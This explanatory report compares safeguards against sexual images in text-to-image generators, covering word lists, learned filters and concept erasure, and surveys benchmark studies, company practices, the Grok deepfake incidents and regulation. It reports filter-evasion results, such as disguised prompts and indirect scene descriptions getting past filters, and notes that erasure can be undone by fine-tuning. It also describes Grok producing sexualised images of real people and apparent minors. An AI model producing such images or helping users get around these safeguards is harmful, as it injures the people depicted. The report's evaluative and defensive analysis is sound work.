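Erasure did better in a smaller test. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used sexual prompts from I2P and the same version of Stable Diffusion. The original model produced unsafe pictures 72.64% of the time. SafeGen, which retrains the model, reduced this to 2.49%, UCE to 13.93%, and SafeGuider, which the paper classes as content moderation, to 11.44%. SafeGen lowered the CLIP score on ordinary prompts from 26.56 to 24.64. SafeGuider hardly changed it (26.27) but took 6.25 seconds per picture instead of 0.58. The test did not include a word list.

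Jing and colleagues' own method, PromptSafe, uses a learned filter to steer prompts rather than refuse them. A classifier rates each prompt's risk from 0 to 1. PromptSafe multiplies a learned set of numbers by this rating and adds the result to the encoded prompt, which steers risky requests toward safer pictures and barely changes harmless ones. It produced unsafe pictures for 1.99% of the sexual prompts, with a CLIP score of 26.30. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 201 pictures. If that was the test's size, PromptSafe produced one fewer unsafe picture than SafeGen.

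### Why did the word list do so well?

Zhang and colleagues built the word list from the prompts they tested it on. They had GPT-4o extract keywords from every prompt, then used the 20 or so most frequent words in most categories. For logos, cartoon characters and politicians, they listed every name that appeared in the prompts. A moderator can't do this, because users' future prompts are unknown. The supplement describes the list as a tool for identifying risky prompts in this benchmark, and it does that well. Its result of 0.021 is weak evidence of how a list written in advance would perform.

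The prompts also used unusually plain wording. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite them to be clear and to "emphasize" their category. It refused to rewrite the pornographic prompts, so they trained another language model to rewrite those in the same way. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, was 86 for the finished prompts and 2,587 for I2P. In some categories, such as blood, a single keyword could identify about 90% of the prompts.

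The filter results do not count false blocks, so a filter that refused every prompt would also score 0.000, as the four filters did. The list's entries suggest false blocks would be common. They include "action" and "physical" under pornography, "store" and "cash" under theft, "bag" under illegal trade, and "power" under political metaphor. A service that used the whole list would refuse requests for an action figure, a book store or a power station.

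Zhang and colleagues also tested the filters on disguised prompts. They took 50 prompts from each category and rewrote them with five automated methods designed to get past filters. For each filter, the table shows the share that yielded risky pictures under the method that worked best against it.

| Filter | Explicit: original | Explicit: disguised | Borderline: original | Borderline: disguised |
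|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0% | 90% | 0% | 84% |
| Learned text filter | 4% | 56% | 2% | 66% |
| Image filter for sexual content | 14% | 58% | 6% | 64% |
| All four together | 0% | 48% | 0% | 60% |

The word list went from the best single filter to the worst when prompts were disguised. These results are worst cases, and the least effective method of disguising prompts got explicit pictures past the word list for only 2% of them. The most effective method still matters to a service, because users can share what works. Zhang and colleagues did not run the disguised prompts through the erased models, so this part of the study cannot show whether erasure would have stopped more of them.

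### A study in which text filters failed

In-generation detection performed far better than text filters in the study by Yang, Huang and colleagues. They compared their detector with seven text filters on 647 prompts from I2P and 647 ordinary captions from COCO, and counted every I2P prompt as unsafe. The table shows results for their detector and four of the filters.

| Detector | Accuracy | AUC |
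|---|---|---|
| In-generation detection | 91.0% | 0.955 |
| Learned text filter (the one Zhang and colleagues used) | 58.8% | 0.587 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 57.5% | 0.889 |
| Latent Guard | 57.3% | 0.669 |
| GuardT2I | 51.7% | 0.872 |

The learned text filter let only 1.3% of explicit requests succeed in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, but on I2P it scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is mainly because many I2P prompts look innocuous.

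Accuracy understates how well some of the filters distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones. OpenAI's service and GuardT2I usually gave unsafe prompts higher risk scores, as their AUCs show, but few scores reached the blocking threshold. A lower threshold would have raised their accuracy considerably. A three-layer version of the in-generation detector had the same problem, with an AUC of 0.965 but an accuracy of only 50.2%.

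The threshold also helps explain Latent Guard's low score. In their own test on I2P and COCO, Liu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.701 after adjusting the threshold for those prompts. Their AUC was also higher, at 0.749, but the threshold does not affect AUC. The two teams used different samples of prompts. Even Liu and colleagues' higher scores are well below Latent Guard's scores on CoPro.

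A more serious problem is that Yang, Huang and colleagues treated every I2P prompt as unsafe, whatever picture it produced. When Zhang and colleagues generated one picture for each of 3,270 I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, only 33.6% of the pictures were risky. If that share held here, a detector that predicted every picture perfectly would flag 33.6% of the I2P prompts and none of the captions, for an accuracy of (33.6% + 100%) ÷ 2, or about 67%. The in-generation detector scored 91%, so it must have flagged many prompts whose pictures would have been harmless.

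The detector may partly have learned to recognise where a prompt came from. It was trained and tested on unsafe prompts from I2P and safe ones from COCO. Prompts for AI art and captions of everyday photographs produce different-looking pictures even when both are harmless. When Yang, Huang and colleagues trained a version to sort prompts into COCO and the seven I2P categories, it recognised 94% of the COCO captions but at most 67% of the prompts in any I2P category.

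A test on 4chan posts partly answers this objection, because those posts had been selected for grammar resembling COCO captions. The detector's accuracy was 89.7%, so it must have flagged at least 79% of the posts. But only 23.1% of Chen and colleagues' pictures from 4chan prompts were unsafe, so the detector was not simply predicting unsafe pictures. It may have responded to offensive intent, or to the damaged pictures that such posts often produce. Wukong and FlowGuard avoid this problem by training on labels for individual pictures.

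The detector's false blocks would also be a problem in everyday use. On the sexual category, it classified 179 of 200 prompts correctly and missed 12 of the 100 unsafe ones, so it must have wrongly flagged 9 of the 100 captions. At those rates, about 91% of its blocks would be mistakes on a service where 1% of prompts seek explicit images.

### Did erasure really leave 76% of sexual prompts unsafe?

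Yang, Huang and colleagues also compared their detector with ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion. They describe the figures for those two methods as the share of prompts that produced images in which NudeNet detected nudity.

| Method | Sexual | Violence | Hate | Illegal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 76% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 42% | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 58% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
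| In-generation detection | 12% | 13% | 2% | 13% |

These figures cannot mean what the description implies. If they did, ESD would have produced nudity for 97% of the prompts about violence and every prompt about hate, but only 76% of the sexual ones. Li, Gu and colleagues found nudity in 36.0% of the unedited model's pictures from I2P's sexual prompts and 6.8% of ESD's. A rate of 76% for ESD would be roughly double the unedited model's rate.

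The results make more sense if the table shows the share of pictures *without* nudity. ESD would then have produced nudity for 24% of the sexual prompts and 3% of the violent ones. For the sexual prompts, weak steering would have left nudity in 58% of pictures and strong steering in 42%, which is the expected order. This reading is an inference and does not explain everything. In a separate table for disguised prompts, strong steering does better than weak steering with the figures read as printed, while ESD's figure is again 76% on a set of sexual I2P prompts.

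The figures in the in-generation detector's row match the share of unsafe prompts it failed to flag, whether or not those prompts led to nudity, so they aren't comparable with the other rows. The paper's text also gives the detector's average as 9.83%, while the table gives 10.45%. The comparison therefore can't be used as evidence against erasure, although it doesn't show that erasure works well either.

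### What would a fair comparison need?

A fair test needs harmless prompts as well as explicit ones, and some of the harmless ones should be difficult. COCO captions are too easy, because hardly any mention bodies, medicine or art. The paired prompts in *OVERT*, from Cheng and colleagues, would be more useful, because they show whether a safeguard responds to what a prompt requests or only to its wording.

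Filters can refuse harmless prompts and erasure can spoil the pictures they produce, so the test also needs a measure that covers both mistakes. One option is the share of harmless requests that end in a usable picture. Suppose a filter refuses 5% of harmless prompts and leaves the rest untouched, while an erased model refuses none but spoils 8% of the pictures. The share is 95% for the filter and 92% for the erased model. FID would not measure this difference, because it compares whole collections of pictures and a filter doesn't alter any. Researchers would adjust each safeguard until all of them preserved the same share of harmless requests, then compare how many explicit pictures remained.

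The word list would have to be built from prompts outside the test, ideally by a moderator who had never seen the test. The explicit requests would include plain wording, ordinary rewording, other languages and disguised prompts, with results reported separately for each because the ranking of the methods changes so much between them. Each prompt would need several images made from different random seeds, and the same judge would have to check the original model's images to show how much nudity there was to remove.

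Researchers should test erasure with nudity as its only target, as well as with the broader one. They would also need to repeat the comparison on current generators, where many methods tuned for Stable Diffusion 1.4 work less well. *Obliviate* (2026) uses *T2I-RiskyPrompt* and I2P to test erasure on three newer generators that build images piece by piece. It compares erasure with steering and other erasure methods, but not with a word list or a learned filter.

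## What do image services and open-model developers use now?

When OpenAI introduced DALL·E 3 in October 2023, blocklists were one of its seven safeguards against sexual images. OpenAI's description of a 2026 successor doesn't mention blocklists. Among developers who publish their models' weights, Black Forest Labs and Stability AI describe training that fits the definition of learned erasure, although they don't call it that. Several other companies disclose too little to tell which methods they use.

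### Seven safeguards in DALL·E 3

OpenAI began by filtering the most explicit images out of the training data. Six more safeguards applied once a user made a request:

- ChatGPT, which wrote the prompts that DALL·E 3 received, could decline to write one.
- A text classifier checked the user's conversation with ChatGPT, and the system refused prompts that broke the rules.
- Blocklists covered several categories of content.
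- ChatGPT rewrote the user's text, removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms.
- An image classifier checked every finished picture, and the system could withhold it.
- When that classifier detected a suggestive picture, the system tried again, with guidance away from such images.

DALL·E 3 had somewhat different safeguards in its API than in ChatGPT, so the results of testing one don't necessarily apply to the other.

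Even for names, which suit blocklists best, OpenAI added a second safeguard. In an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images contained public figures. The model occasionally drew these people when the prompt didn't name them, which a list of names can't prevent. OpenAI extended the blocklist and added a classifier to remove images of public figures after generation.

OpenAI's classifier for suggestive images had trouble with pictures that were mostly harmless. OpenAI tested it on 64 difficult images, many with only a small offensive area, and the first version caught one. After OpenAI tuned the classifier and corrected its training labels, it caught 31. OpenAI then made new training images by pasting a suggestive picture over a fifth of a harmless one. It also pasted harmless pieces into other pictures, so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting the join.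 This raised the number caught to 41, and checking three sections of each picture instead of only the centre raised it to 50 of the 64.

### OpenAI's later systems

When OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, trained classifiers checked each request before it reached the generator, according to its system card. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, in September, OpenAI describes using a language model at that stage instead.

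The system also analyses an uploaded picture together with the instruction. A word list covers only the instruction, which may look like a request to change an outfit.

OpenAI no longer presents a word list as one of its safeguards, though it may still use one that the 2.5 card doesn't mention. The language model now does a list's job by refusing requests before any image is generated.

On OpenAI's provocative sexual prompts, the larger 2.5 model produced unsafe pictures 0.52% of the time, compared with 1.04% for the smaller one and 2.07% for Images 2.0. These percentages fit a test of 193 prompts with one, two and four unsafe pictures. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the new models and the old one on this measure. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%, so the test can't show that version 2.5 is safer.

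The system relies on blocking much more for sexual content than for violence. With the larger model, it blocked nearly nine in ten of the sexual prompts but only 16.3% of the violence prompts, while 83.1% of the violence prompts produced a harmless picture. OpenAI doesn't report what the model would draw with the checks turned off, so outsiders can't tell how much its training suppresses nudity. The card also doesn't include a test of harmless prompts, so the rate of false blocks is unknown.

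OpenAI has since published a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, so these figures don't describe its newest system.

### Google and Midjourney

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for one of Google's image generators, lists the generator's main safeguards as training-data filtering, conditional pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, safety policies, and "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". Conditional pre-training usually means labelling training examples by some property so that the label can later steer the model, but the card doesn't specify which properties Google labelled. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training on ratings of the model's output) can teach a model not to draw nudity, which would count as learned erasure. The card doesn't specify whether Google used them for that purpose, or whether the safety filtering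 includes a word list.

The card compares the model's image quality with that of five other generators, but gives no rate for sexual images or false blocks. It refers readers to the underlying language model's card for further safety details.

Customers have to guess why Google refuses a request. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one customer complains that prompts with ordinary clothing words such as "bikini" and "swimwear" are often blocked, even for advertising. The thread's title attributes the refusals to "IMAGE_SAFETY" filtering, which suggests that Google checked the picture rather than matching the prompt against a word list. If so, the clothing words mattered only because of what they led the model to draw.

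Midjourney tells users that it "will block some text and image inputs automatically", but doesn't explain how in its guidelines. *Provision record*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows the same sentence in a copy captured on 11 September 2026. Midjourney announced in 2023 that an AI moderator would replace its banned words. It doesn't say in the guidelines whether it still uses that moderator or has kept any word list.

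Midjourney also warns that a prompt may break its rules even if nothing blocks it, so users can't learn the rules from what the filter accepts. The rules cover nudity and fetishes, but also "people in showers, on toilets", even if the picture shows nothing explicit.

### What developers build into open weights

Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, gives an unusually full account of safety work on open weights. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company removes several categories of nude and pornographic images from the training data, along with known images of child sexual abuse. The company then trains the finished model further, in several rounds, to make it harder to produce sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. It calls this "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model". This is learned erasure as defined here, although Black Forest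 Labs doesn't disclose the training formula or which layers it changes.

The company hired Cinder, an outside firm, to test five models in the FLUX.2 family before release. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some direct and some disguised. It also asked the models that can edit pictures to undress or combine people in uploaded images. Human labellers judged the results, partly by whether a real person in the output was undressed and still identifiable.

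Further training reduced the number of successful attacks by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the models. The released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The smaller FLUX.2 models, which are easiest to run on a home computer, had the fewest.

These results are stronger than most evidence on erasure in one respect, because they come from recent models that people actually use rather than from Stable Diffusion 1.4. But Black Forest Labs paid for the test and competes with the companies whose models did badly. The published chart shows each model's rate relative to the worst one, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers can't tell how often an attack on FLUX.2 succeeds. The test also covers only images of real people and of children, and doesn't measure how often the models generate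 lawful nudes of invented adults or how many harmless pictures the extra training spoiled.

The main weakness of erasure in open-weight models is that users can undo it with further training. Black Forest Labs says it couldn't directly measure whether its safeguards survive such training, but it expects that getting around them would take more skill, data and computing power than with other models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of how developers' choices affect misuse, found that some of the developers it examined reported tests for sexual content, but none mentioned tests after further training.

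The company's licences for its most capable open models require users to run filters. However, the FLUX.2 releases include two small models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such requirement. Anyone can legally run these two models without a filter, so the suppression inside the weights matters most for them.

In its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI describes similar steps for Stable Diffusion. Classifiers filter the training data. Testers then try to make the model produce adult nudity and sexual activity, because the company treats that ability as a sign that a model might also produce sexual images of children. If they find harmful abilities, the model is trained further "to remove those concepts prior to any release". This further training is also learned erasure, at least in intention. The company reports that none of its models had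 problems of this kind that year, so it isn't clear how often it needed this step.

Stability AI also uses what it calls safety LoRAs. A LoRA (low-rank adapter) is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. Users can skip a LoRA supplied as a separate file as easily as they can skip a blocklist, but they can't simply leave out one that the developer merged into the model before publication. Stability AI doesn't disclose which method it uses.

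Stability AI checks prompts on its hosted service with its own text filters, and uploaded images with a classifier. The company doesn't say whether the text filters match words, classify meaning or do both. *Stable Safety*, which lists the company's current commitments, mentions filters on training data, prompts and outputs, but not removing concepts from a trained model.

Technical reports from Chinese developers describe filtering images before training, which is different from learned erasure. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes a seven-stage data preparation process that includes a filter for sexual, violent and other offensive material. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes using a ready-made classifier to remove potentially inappropriate images.

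### How much does data filtering achieve?

Every open-weight developer mentioned here filters its training data, so the effect of filtering matters more in practice than the effect of any particular erasure method. Stable Diffusion's history suggests that filtering can have a large effect. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that people who make sexual images found little use for version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data. After a backlash, Stability AI appears to have returned to training on sexual material with Stable Diffusion XL in 2023, and sexual uses rose sharply. The model's technical report didn't give details of sexual content in the training data, and changes in design or users' preferences may also have contributed to the rise, according to the study.

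A controlled experiment found a smaller effect. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on collections with different shares of unsafe images, as judged by the classifier LlavaGuard. The table shows how often the models then produced unsafe images on 4,000 prompts. Each figure is an average of two training runs, except in the second row, which had one.

| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe pictures produced |
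|---|---|
| 0% | 15.6% |
| 0.6% | 18.4% |
| 1.21% (the original share) | 19.8% |
| 9.6% | 25.6% |

Removing every image that LlavaGuard flagged reduced unsafe pictures by only about a fifth. These classifiers detect several kinds of harm, so the figures aren't rates of nudity, and some of the 15.6% may be false alarms. The zero also depends on which classifier is used. Of the images that LlavaGuard rated safe, Stable Diffusion's own image checker flagged 2.1%, and another classifier, LlamaGuard-3, flagged 12.5%. When a developer reports only that a classifier removed unsafe images, readers can't tell how many remained or what the model can still generate.

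### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, built by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that a picture and a few words were enough to undress children or put them in sexualised positions. It puts the number of child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000 and links to research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

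AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports on a sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people, mostly women, in minimal clothing. This figure doesn't measure consent, and some of these people may have asked for the pictures themselves.

On 14 January, X announced that "technological measures" would stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to DW. X also said it would block users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. TechSpot adds that only paying subscribers could now create or edit images through the Grok account on X. X didn't explain in its statement how the measures worked.

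The restrictions initially had mixed results. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the ban on undressing people wasn't yet working, and TechSpot mentioned reports that it was easy to bypass. But AI Forensics found that the share of pictures showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Since X announced the measures only on the 14th, some safeguard or change in use must have come earlier.

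AI Forensics found that, despite X's restrictions, people could still use Grok's own website or app to produce far more explicit images than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, it was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarises a WIRED investigation. Researchers told the magazine that by June, filters added since January appeared to have reduced the digital undressing of real people, and some users complained about tighter moderation. But WIRED also found explicit videos of apparently invented women, and users often got past the filters by describing a scene indirectly instead of using explicit terms.

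This last detail suggests that wording affected at least one of Grok's filters. It doesn't prove that xAI used a word list, since a trained text classifier can fail in the same way. A word list also couldn't enforce X's announced rule by itself. It could block prompts containing "bikini", but it couldn't detect whether an uploaded photograph showed a real person, and it would also block a request for a cartoon seal in a bikini.

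Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation in January and published an update in October (Ofcom, 2026). Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission is also investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle considers the Commission's investigation a test of whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of its existing rules.

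### Does the law prescribe a method?

Most of the relevant laws specify what a company must prevent or remove but let it choose the method. China is the main exception, because its standard for generative AI services calls for a keyword list.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it prescribe a method for generators? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban under the AI Act | No systems for sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or for child sexual abuse material | No |
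| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | People must not create or request sexual deepfakes of adults without consent | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms must act against illegal intimate images | No |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours | No |
| China's security requirements for generative AI | Services must keep a keyword library and pass refusal tests | Yes, together with results |

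A developer could use filters, erasure or both to try to provide the adequate safeguards expected under the EU's ban, but a word list would be enough only if it worked.

The EU's transparency rules also leave the choice of method open. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, using a template in which they describe how they removed illegal content. The template gives "blacklists, keywords, and model-based classifiers" as examples, but requires only a general description and protects trade secrets. In its summary for FLUX 3, *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Black Forest Labs describes its measures as "preprocessing, deduplication and filtering". That description doesn't specify whether the company used a word list, a classifier or something else to filter the model's more than one billion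 training images.

Britain's 2025 Act makes it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, so it targets the user rather than the design of the generator. The Online Safety Act covers platforms where such images spread. Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom's codes recommend measures for complying with the Online Safety Act, but platforms may use others that meet the same duties. In December 2025, the British government announced that it would outlaw nudification tools themselves.

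The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act applies after someone has published an image, so it doesn't require image generators to block any requests.

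China's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords covering 17 kinds of risk, with at least 200 for the category that includes violence and pornography. Services can check what users type with keywords, classifiers or similar means. A national standard with the same purpose followed in November 2025.

The 2024 requirements also limit both kinds of error. A service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and at most 5% of a set that it should answer. The second limit is unusual, since most of the other rules penalise services only for missing forbidden requests. But a service can meet both limits and still refuse far more harmless requests than forbidden ones. If 1% of its requests were forbidden and its everyday error rates matched the limits, it would correctly refuse 9,500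 out of every million requests and wrongly refuse 49,500, so about 84% of its refusals would be mistakes. Everyday requests are probably easier to judge than the test questions, so the real share should be lower.
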